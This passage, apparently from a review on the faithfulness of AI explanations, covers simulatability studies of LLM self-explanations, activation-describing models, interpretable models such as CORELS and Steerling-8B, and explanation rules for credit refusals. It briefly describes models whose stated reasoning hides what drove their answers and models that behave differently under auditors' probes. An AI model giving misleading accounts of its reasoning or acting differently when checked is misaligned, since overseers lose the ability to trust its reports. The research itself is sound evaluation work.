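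This support is weak because it comes from two models and is measured against the hint test, which has its own problems. Gradients also miss large effects when a small change makes no difference, as in the alarm example. The shares add up gradients over tokens, so a model that writes longer reasoning will tend to have a higher reasoning share because of length alone.

Even a perfect measurement would not show whether the text is true. A hint can lead the model to invent an argument for B, and that argument can then lead it to answer B. All three conditions can hold in this case, although the text leaves out why the model favoured B. Like the experiment on direct and indirect effects, this measure shows only whether influence passes through the text.

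### Predicting the model's next answer

Explanations written after the answer need a different test, since removing them cannot change the answer. One option is to check whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, which researchers call simulatability.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies it to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions built from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answers. The researchers then formed 7,000 pairs by matching each question with another from the same dataset, usually one that differed in only one or two features. Another language model, the predictor, saw the first question and answer and guessed the original model's answer to the second question, once with the explanation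 and once without.

A predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors from 72.50% to 82.05%, which cut their errors by 34.7% (9.55/27.50). Across the 18 models, the reduction in errors ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It rose with size among the Qwen models, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

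Some explanations failed badly despite these averages. For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The average gain was lowest on the dataset of such dilemmas, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes dataset. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on these dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning its explanations made predictions worse.

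Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from self-explanations | Gain from outside explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
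| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. If so, that knowledge adds little here, because the outside explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. The advantage may also have another cause. A model that gives age a lot of weight when it diagnoses patients may also emphasise age whenever it writes about them, without any insight into how it reached a particular diagnosis.

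Showing that an explanation predicts a model's answers is weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism that produced them. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it used different steps. Its explanation could still get a perfect gain on sums that Claude gets right, because carrying the 1 gives the same answers. The test measures only behaviour, and only on the kinds of question in the sample.

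The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 percentage points on average, while the other three improved by 11 to 12. Without an explanation, every predictor too often predicted that the second answer would differ from the first, and explanations reduced that error. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting this bias in the predictors rather than from revealing how the model decides.

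People may benefit even less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some explanations turned a correct guess into a wrong one. For example, one participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

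The volunteers' confidence rose a lot while their accuracy barely rose, as one would expect if the explanations were more plausible than faithful, though the study is small and the model is old. Language models used as predictors in the same study gained much more accuracy, about 15 or 30 percentage points depending on their strength. They matched the volunteers' guesses only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for tests with people. The model predictors also gained slightly less from chains of thought than from explanations written afterwards, so reasoning written before the answer was no better a guide to later behaviour.

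### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations because they rest on three assumptions that fail for language models. The first is that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but one model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. The second is that similar inputs get similar answers only if the reasoning is similar, but a change of punctuation can alter an answer. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently, so a tester can remove the important ones and see the prediction change. But a language model may rely on what it learned in training and keep calling a review positive after the tester has removed all the emotional words.

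Random variation in a model's answers and sensitivity to wording are reasons to repeat a test with several runs and phrasings, rather than to abandon it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that randomness would have limited even a perfect predictor to a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. The objection to removing words is stronger, but it does not apply to a test that compares complete, realistic questions.

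Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. But they say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

A model can also express an explanation as an edit. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had models classify a text, rewrite it as lightly as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the new version. This is a definite claim that anyone can check by running the model again. The flip rate is the share of rewrites that work:

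flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[ f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ) ],

where f(x) here is the predicted label, xᵢ′ is the rewritten text, and 1[…] equals 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not. If 80 of 100 rewrites change the label, the flip rate is 0.8.

The experiments covered ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The test material was film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one may or may not follow from the other. The flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the right answer.

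Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding what their decisions depend on. But a model doesn't need self-knowledge to turn a positive review into a negative one. It can replace "wonderful" with "dreadful", and any competent classifier will change its answer. A larger model is likely to be better at both rewriting and classifying. Replacing a model's own rewrites with those of other models, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did with explanations, would help separate self-knowledge from general skill.

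A prompt can make a model's explanations look better but describe the model less accurately. When the researchers told models to identify the reasons for their answer before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to the human evidence, but the flip rate fell.

### Describing internal activity in words

Some researchers train language models to describe internal activity rather than answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), one task is to describe what activates a particular direction inside a network. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" activate the direction, a good description is "city names".

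*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes two related methods. An activation oracle answers questions about a model's internal activity, after training on questions whose answers its developers know from the text that produced the activity. A natural language autoencoder pairs one model that turns activity into a description with another that turns the description back into activity. Its score is the share of the variation in the original activity that the reconstruction reproduces. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activity, but not that its statements are true. These descriptions contain false claims about the input text, and further training does not make them less frequent.

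Grading descriptions against the input text has another problem, because the describing model may infer the text and answer from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving a language model the text and the question but no internal activity. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. The table gives average accuracy when the same type of model served as both target and describer.

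| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT (trained to answer questions about activity) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes (inserts activity into a model without training) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activity and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary model, which again averaged 0.64. The equal scores show that these questions can't distinguish a description of the target's computation from an answer based on the target's input, but they don't prove that LIT ignored the activity.

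To tell these apart, Li and colleagues trained the target, but not the describer, on facts about invented people. Both methods then scored zero on all six kinds of fact, such as country and favourite food. When the target had learned facts that did not fit the stereotypes suggested by the people's names, the describer's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts.

Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment, so that the describer had learned about the invented people and the target had not. LIT now gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact, even though the target did not have this information. Guessing would explain some of this, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers, but they conclude that the describer was reporting its own knowledge. These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger describers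 may do better. Li and colleagues suggest testing them on questions that the target and the describer answer differently. If the describer switches to the target's answer when given access to the target's activity, that would be evidence that it is reading the activity.

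## Would models built to be interpretable remove the problem?

If nobody can read a model, every explanation of it needs a test. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should instead use models they can read for decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment.

According to the argument for interpretable models, a separate explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be a readable copy of it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that doesn't match everywhere is wrong for some people, and they can't tell who they are. For example, if it agrees with the model for 90% of defendants, it is wrong for one in ten.

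Matching the model's outputs does not make an explanation faithful either. Rudin points out that most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a rule based on race could imitate such a model fairly well while giving a false account of what it computes. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

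### Models short enough to read

One alternative is CORELS, an algorithm that looks for the list of if-then rules with the smallest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules for predicting arrest within two years:

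1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It has about the same rates of true and false positives as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see that the list doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

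The dilemma applies most strongly to an explanation that stands in for the whole model. A narrower claim can be exactly true without copying the model. For example, it can be true that the two-sensor alarm would still have sounded with one sensor off. Rudin would call many such results summaries or trends rather than explanations, so the disagreement is partly about words.

A readable model can also be summarised in more than one way. For a man of 19 with four prior offences, the first rule decides the case, but the third rule would give the same prediction if he were 30. A summary could cite his age because the first rule uses it, or omit his age because being 30 would not change the prediction. Anyone could read the loan model's formula, but a notice with room for two reasons still left out heavy credit use. With a readable model, though, people can check any summary against the whole model.

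Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. For lending, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021) lists several types of accurate, interpretable models, including explainable boosting machines. These add up a separate curve for each feature and can also include terms for pairs of features, such as one for the joint effect of heavy credit use and a short credit history.

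Some simple models are less accurate than opaque ones, as logistic regression was compared with XGBoost in Thackshanaramana's study. Rudin claims only that a readable model of similar accuracy usually exists, and accepts that finding one takes computing time and expertise that many organisations lack. One proposed remedy is to ban deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when the Rashomon set (the models that perform about equally well) contains a readable one.

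The argument also assumes that people can understand the model. Rudin cites a psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. Three rules fit within that limit, but a linear model with 100 features exceeds it, even though every number in it is visible. Readers also need to know the subject to recognize a misleading pattern, such as the link between asthma and a lower risk of death, which appeared in a readable model.

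### The price for photographs

A photograph has no short list of meaningful features. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) modifies a standard type of image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and mixes information between them at every layer. The modified version, HiT, allows almost no mixing, so the class score is exactly a sum of contributions from the patches.

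HiT classified 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 83.6% for the best ordinary model in the comparison. Replacing a simple averaging step with one that mixes neighbouring patches raised the accuracy of a smaller version from 65.6% to 75.9%, but made its explanations less precise. Much of the accuracy gap therefore seems to arise because HiT's design does not allow this mixing.

HiT's built-in maps mostly did better than Grad-CAM maps of the same model on insertion and deletion, and they changed when Jeanneret and colleagues randomised the model's weights. But a patch's contribution does not equal the drop in score from covering it, because HiT's attention weights have to add up to 1, so covering one patch changes the weights of the others. The maps also show where the evidence is but not how the model used it. In Rudin's example, a network's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse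 flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

### A language model with named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built explanations into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they accept that explanation methods applied after training can work, but argue that nothing guarantees it. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't push a model to divide its activity into meaningful units or to respond sensibly when a word is missing. They designed Steerling's training to encourage both, and to link each output to the input, to concepts and to training data.

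Steerling learns by filling in tokens hidden behind a mask, so a mask is a familiar sign that an input token is absent. Madsen and colleagues use the mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. This makes the inputs at both ends of the path familiar, but the steps in between blend a mask with a word. The paper calls these blends states the model was trained on, but the training described never includes them. A familiar baseline also does not remove the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for Integrated Gradients.

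For concepts, the team first needed labels. A language model tagged millions of passages, and clustering reduced about 14 million different tags to 33,732 named concepts, such as a topic or a tone. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text. Steerling predicts each token from a vector h, which it splits into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, and u is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual, ε, is whatever is left. The score of an output token y is then

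f = k·W + u·W + ε·W,

where W is the vector of output weights for y. Each concept's contribution is its activity times a number that is fixed for that token. Extra penalties during training push concept activity to match the labels, push u to capture what the named concepts leave out, and discourage k and u from carrying the same information. In the finished model, up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each score, which is far more than seven items.

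The link to training data is weaker. The system retrieves passages that resemble the output, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused it. They say the similarity should reflect the model's own representation. However, the index of about 11 billion passages contains vectors from a different model, and a small network translates Steerling's activity to match them.

Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On six benchmarks, the tuned Steerling averaged 33.6%, while the three strongest of five competitors averaged between 51.7% and 55.4%.

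These comparisons can't show how much interpretability itself lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data. They found that the module lowered performance slightly, and that the effect did not grow with scale. Their largest training run used about 1/250 of Steerling's computing power, so the effect at full size is an extrapolation.

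### Ways around the named concepts

Because the residual ε is defined as h − k − u, the three parts always add up to h, even if the concepts mean nothing. The error term in an attribution graph keeps the sum exact in the same way. The researchers randomly drop the residual during training to encourage the model to use its concepts, but they don't remove it altogether. Removing it would stop the model from bypassing its concepts, but in a test with a smaller model, this cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing sensible continuations, from about 36% to 31%.

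They measure how much the concepts matter with

concept contribution = (|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|).

Steerling's score of 0.893 after instruction tuning is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones and ignores the signs of their contributions. Suppose the named concepts contribute 6, the unnamed ones −6 and the residual 2. The concepts' contributions cancel, so the total equals the residual's contribution of 2, yet the score is 12/14, or about 0.86.

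| Measure | After pretraining | After further training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concepts and labels, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

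Concept loss is the average error in predicting which concepts a passage contains. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each test passage. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. A loss of 0.002 is therefore weak evidence that Steerling detects the right concepts, although the loss did fall with model size among the smaller models.

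Concept leakage occurs when a concept's activity carries information that its label doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculated contribution of that concept would be correct, but a reader would not learn that gender was involved. The researchers try to limit leakage by replacing some of the model's concept predictions with the correct labels during training.

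None of the four measures tests directly for this kind of leakage. The overlap measure shows a related problem, that information can reach the output without passing through the named concepts. Overlap rose by 85% during instruction tuning (the paper's text calls this a decrease, but its numbers go up). If the unnamed concepts also carry information about sport, a small contribution from "sports" does not show that sport had little influence. A researcher could test for leakage by checking whether the activity of "sports" predicts gender among passages that are equally about sport.

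A concept's label can also be wrong. For the last measure in the table, a language model judges whether the tokens that a concept promotes most strongly fit its label. In one experiment on a smaller model, the researchers phased out the correct labels early in training. The score stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7, but performance on language tasks stayed the same, so a developer could not have detected the problem from performance alone.

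In a separate study, people rated labels for a concept after seeing a list of words typical of the passages with that concept. They gave the automatic labels an average of 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by other people 3.50. This supports the choice of labels for the training text, but it does not show that Steerling's internal concepts have those meanings, because the words came from the passages and not from the model.

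Changing a concept inside the model is a more direct test. Adding a concept's vector to Steerling's earlier activity should make the text express that concept. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model. The pretrained model's average score for expressing the concept was 0.03 out of 2 without steering and 1.07 with it. The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the score to 1.25. Steering gives useful control over the output, but because the model was trained for this test, its success is weaker evidence about what the concepts do in ordinary use.

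### Models already in use

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. But they say that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable form, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Fifteen said the methods had helped significantly, and 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

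Steerling is only a partial exception. Moshkovitz and colleagues define an interpretable model as one with explicit logic on a scale people can follow. Steerling's concept module explains the last step, from h to the output token, but an ordinary 32-layer transformer produces h. If "sports" contributes to an answer, the module cannot show why that concept became active. To find out, a developer would still have to trace the layers below the module with post-hoc methods.

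Switching to an interpretable model also doesn't explain decisions that an older model has already made. If a bank replaces an opaque lending model with a short list of rules, an applicant whom the old model refused still needs an explanation of that model's decision.

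## How should an explanation be checked before a decision rests on it?

Most people who use explanation methods check the results, but often not in a way that tests faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about how they had judged whether explanations were correct. Fifteen compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. Thirteen ran sanity checks, 12 used a quantitative measure, and four ran a study with users. Eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

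Only 10 participants cited rigorous research as a reason for choosing their method, while 18 cited ease of use or good documentation and 16 cited popularity. The sample was not random, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. It was also small. Even in a random sample, eight out of 34 would be consistent with about 12% to 40% of all users.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the percentages are approximate. As they acknowledge, a paper can also define its aim clearly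 without mathematics, so the 11% figure may overstate the problem.

Only three of the 34 participants named regulatory compliance as a goal, but a legal notice is a good case for working out what to check because the law specifies what the explanation is for.

### What a refusal notice must contain

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons. The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a set of rules called Regulation B puts it into practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, explains the details in an official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

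- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.

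The reasons must also come from the stage of the process that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the model's test but a loan officer then refuses the loan, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model doesn't give the reason for the refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind these rules. Lenders who must state their real reasons are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know where they fell short can improve their position or correct an error.

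The CFPB gives two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and list the factors where the applicant falls furthest below that average. The CFPB also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

### How one bank's procedure chooses the reasons

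The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure first groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant would recognise. It then calculates each factor's Shapley value, with the approved reference applicant as the baseline, and lists the factors with the largest values on the notice.

On a traditional scorecard, where the total is a sum of separate factor scores, Shapley values computed against a reference applicant can give exactly the same reasons as the CFPB's first method. Each Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's score on that factor and the reference applicant's, so the two methods agree if the reference applicant has the average factor scores of people who only just passed. But when factors have joint effects, a factor doesn't have a score of its own, and the CFPB's examples don't show how to divide a joint effect among the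 factors.

Shanklin and colleagues have good reasons to prefer a reference applicant who only just qualifies. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving them, and the CFPB's first method makes the same comparison. The procedure allows this choice, but the law does not require it, since the CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

They don't specify how to treat joint effects. In the loan example, delinquency adds 3 to the log-odds and inquiries add 2.5, while a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 only when they occur together. Three reasonable rules for choosing which two reasons to list would each produce a different notice.

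| Rule | Reasons on the notice | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effect when corrected alone | Credit history and credit use | 4 |
| Largest effect when corrected together | Delinquency and either credit history or credit use | 7 |

The second rule would alert the applicant to a clerical error in the figure for credit use, but it counts the same 4 points twice. It also fails when either of two problems alone would trigger a penalty, as with the two-sensor alarm, because neither then appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues raise this objection but do not propose a replacement for the Shapley ranking. The third rule does best here but can't be used to choose between credit history and credit use.

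This lender could avoid the problem by listing all four reasons, which would give the applicant cause to check the credit-use figure. But a lender whose model used dozens of factors would still have to choose which ones to list.

### The US rules in 2026

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that the duty to give reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the CFPB has kept the duty itself.

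In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also changes the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* that the rule takes effect on 21 July 2026 and that a lawsuit seeks to overturn it.

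None of these changes concerns refusal notices. The CFPB's overview page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists them among the subjects Regulation B covers. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic also remains. An inaccurate notice could conceal such discrimination by giving a harmless reason when the real one was the applicant's sex.

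From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The applicant in the loan example could then find the wrong credit-use figure without relying on an attribution method, even if the notice did not mention it.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

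The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a case in which the EU's Court of Justice clarified what this means. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

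On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that the customer must receive a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The description must let her understand which of her personal data the assessment used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor an account of every step in the calculation is enough.

This appears to require more than the US rules do. An American lender can give only "credit use" as a reason, but a list of factors does not explain how they affected the assessment. In the loan example, a European lender would probably have to explain that heavy credit use counted against the applicant because their credit history was short. A ranking of separate factors cannot show that one factor's effect depends on another, whichever attribution method produced it.

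Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly and adversely affected by certain high-risk AI systems also have the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Like the American rule about stages, asking about the system's role establishes whether an explanation of the model is relevant.

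### Checking a notice step by step

Before sending notices, a lender should write down exactly what it is claiming in them. For the Wells Fargo procedure, the claim might be: "Of all the factors scored, these account for the largest shares of the difference in log-odds between this applicant and one who only just qualifies, with joint effects split evenly." Someone else can test whether that claim is true. It covers one applicant, one version of the model, and only refusals that the model alone decided.

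The next step is to record the method in enough detail for someone else to get the same numbers. The record should include how features are grouped, which reference applicant is used, how joint effects are handled, and whether the score is a probability or its log-odds. Grouping the features into ten factors also makes exact Shapley values practical to compute, since with one reference applicant they require only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs of the model.

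The lender can then test the method on models for which it knows the right answer. One test is to retrain the model on shuffled repayment outcomes and see whether the reasons change. Another is to add two invented entries to some of the records and make default more likely only when both are present. After confirming that a model trained on these records relies on the pair, the lender checks whether the notices name either entry. Both may be missing from the list, as credit history and credit use were, and the lender would then learn of this weakness before it harmed an applicant.

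Repeated runs show how much of the list of reasons is due to chance. Hwang and colleagues describe a refused applicant for whom two runs of SHAP shared none of their top three features. An exact calculation with a fixed reference applicant has no sampling noise, but its result may still depend on which reference is used. The lender can repeat the calculation using several people who only just qualified as the reference, and record how often the listed reasons change. It should not average the results over retrained models, because the notice describes the model that refused the loan.

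Finally, the lender can test the model directly by replacing the applicant's factors with the reference values, first one at a time and then in pairs. For ten factors, this takes 55 runs. In the loan example, these runs would show the full effect of correcting credit use alone and whether a correction would change the decision. If the applicant is 6 points over the threshold, the lender would still refuse the loan after the applicant corrected both factors listed on the original notice, but would approve it if the applicant corrected delinquency and credit use.

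These checks do not involve applicants, who have to understand the notice. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that studies with people should measure whether explanations improve performance on a task, not whether people find them satisfying or plausible. To test a refusal notice, a researcher could give volunteers a credit file with one wrong entry and compare how many find it with and without the notice.

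### Comparison with a reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for authors and reviewers that covers many of the same points. They do not present it as an agreed standard.

| Check on the notice | Related items in the checklist | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and its scope | The model, the score and what counts as a feature | No item asks what the explanation asserts |
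| Name the method and baseline | The baseline, the meaning of a missing feature, the path or sampling scheme, and the method's mathematical properties | The checklist is more detailed |
| Test on a randomised model and a planted feature | At least one randomisation test | A planted feature is not required |
| Report variation | Sample sizes, random seeds, variance and a measure of stability | Very similar |
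| Query the model | At least one measure of faithfulness | The measure need not test the claim that users will rely on |

The checklist also has a useful item for known failure modes that may apply. A lender could use it to disclose that the procedure may omit factors with large joint effects.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model made of decision trees, which uses 14 features to estimate the probability of default. TreeSHAP explains the estimates by comparison with 1,000 training records. They report a successful randomisation test and warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, but they omit the stability measure that the checklist calls for.

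Even with a complete report, a lender would still have to judge whether the baseline suits the notice and whether the attributions are accurate enough. Comparing an applicant with the training records shows why their estimate differs from the average, which may not be why they failed to qualify. On accuracy, the example gives an infidelity of 0.012 when random noise changes the features. Infidelity is an average squared error, so taking its square root shows that the attributions typically mispredict changes in the probability of default by about 11 percentage points. That could be larger than many of the changes themselves. The checklist requires reporting the infidelity but doesn't set a maximum.

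### What the checks leave undecided

A lender can test how three rules for selecting reasons differ, but deciding which reasons are "principal" also requires a judgement about the purpose of the notice, which no test can provide. Regulators could make that judgement for all lenders by adding an example in which factors have joint effects to the official interpretation.

A notice can pass every check even when the refusal was a mistake. If a clerk entered the wrong credit-use figure, a notice that gives "credit use" as the reason still accurately describes what the model scored. The car's age may be a true reason for the refusal but a poor predictor of whether this applicant would repay. To find such mistakes, someone has to compare the records with the facts and the model's predictions with whether borrowers later repaid.

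A lender could also give outside auditors a different model from the one that makes its decisions. Slack and colleagues showed that even a single model can behave differently on real applications and on the artificial ones that explanation methods generate. An auditor can guard against both problems by obtaining past applications and the scores recorded at the time, then checking that the model reproduces those scores. Even if it does, the model may treat altered applications differently.
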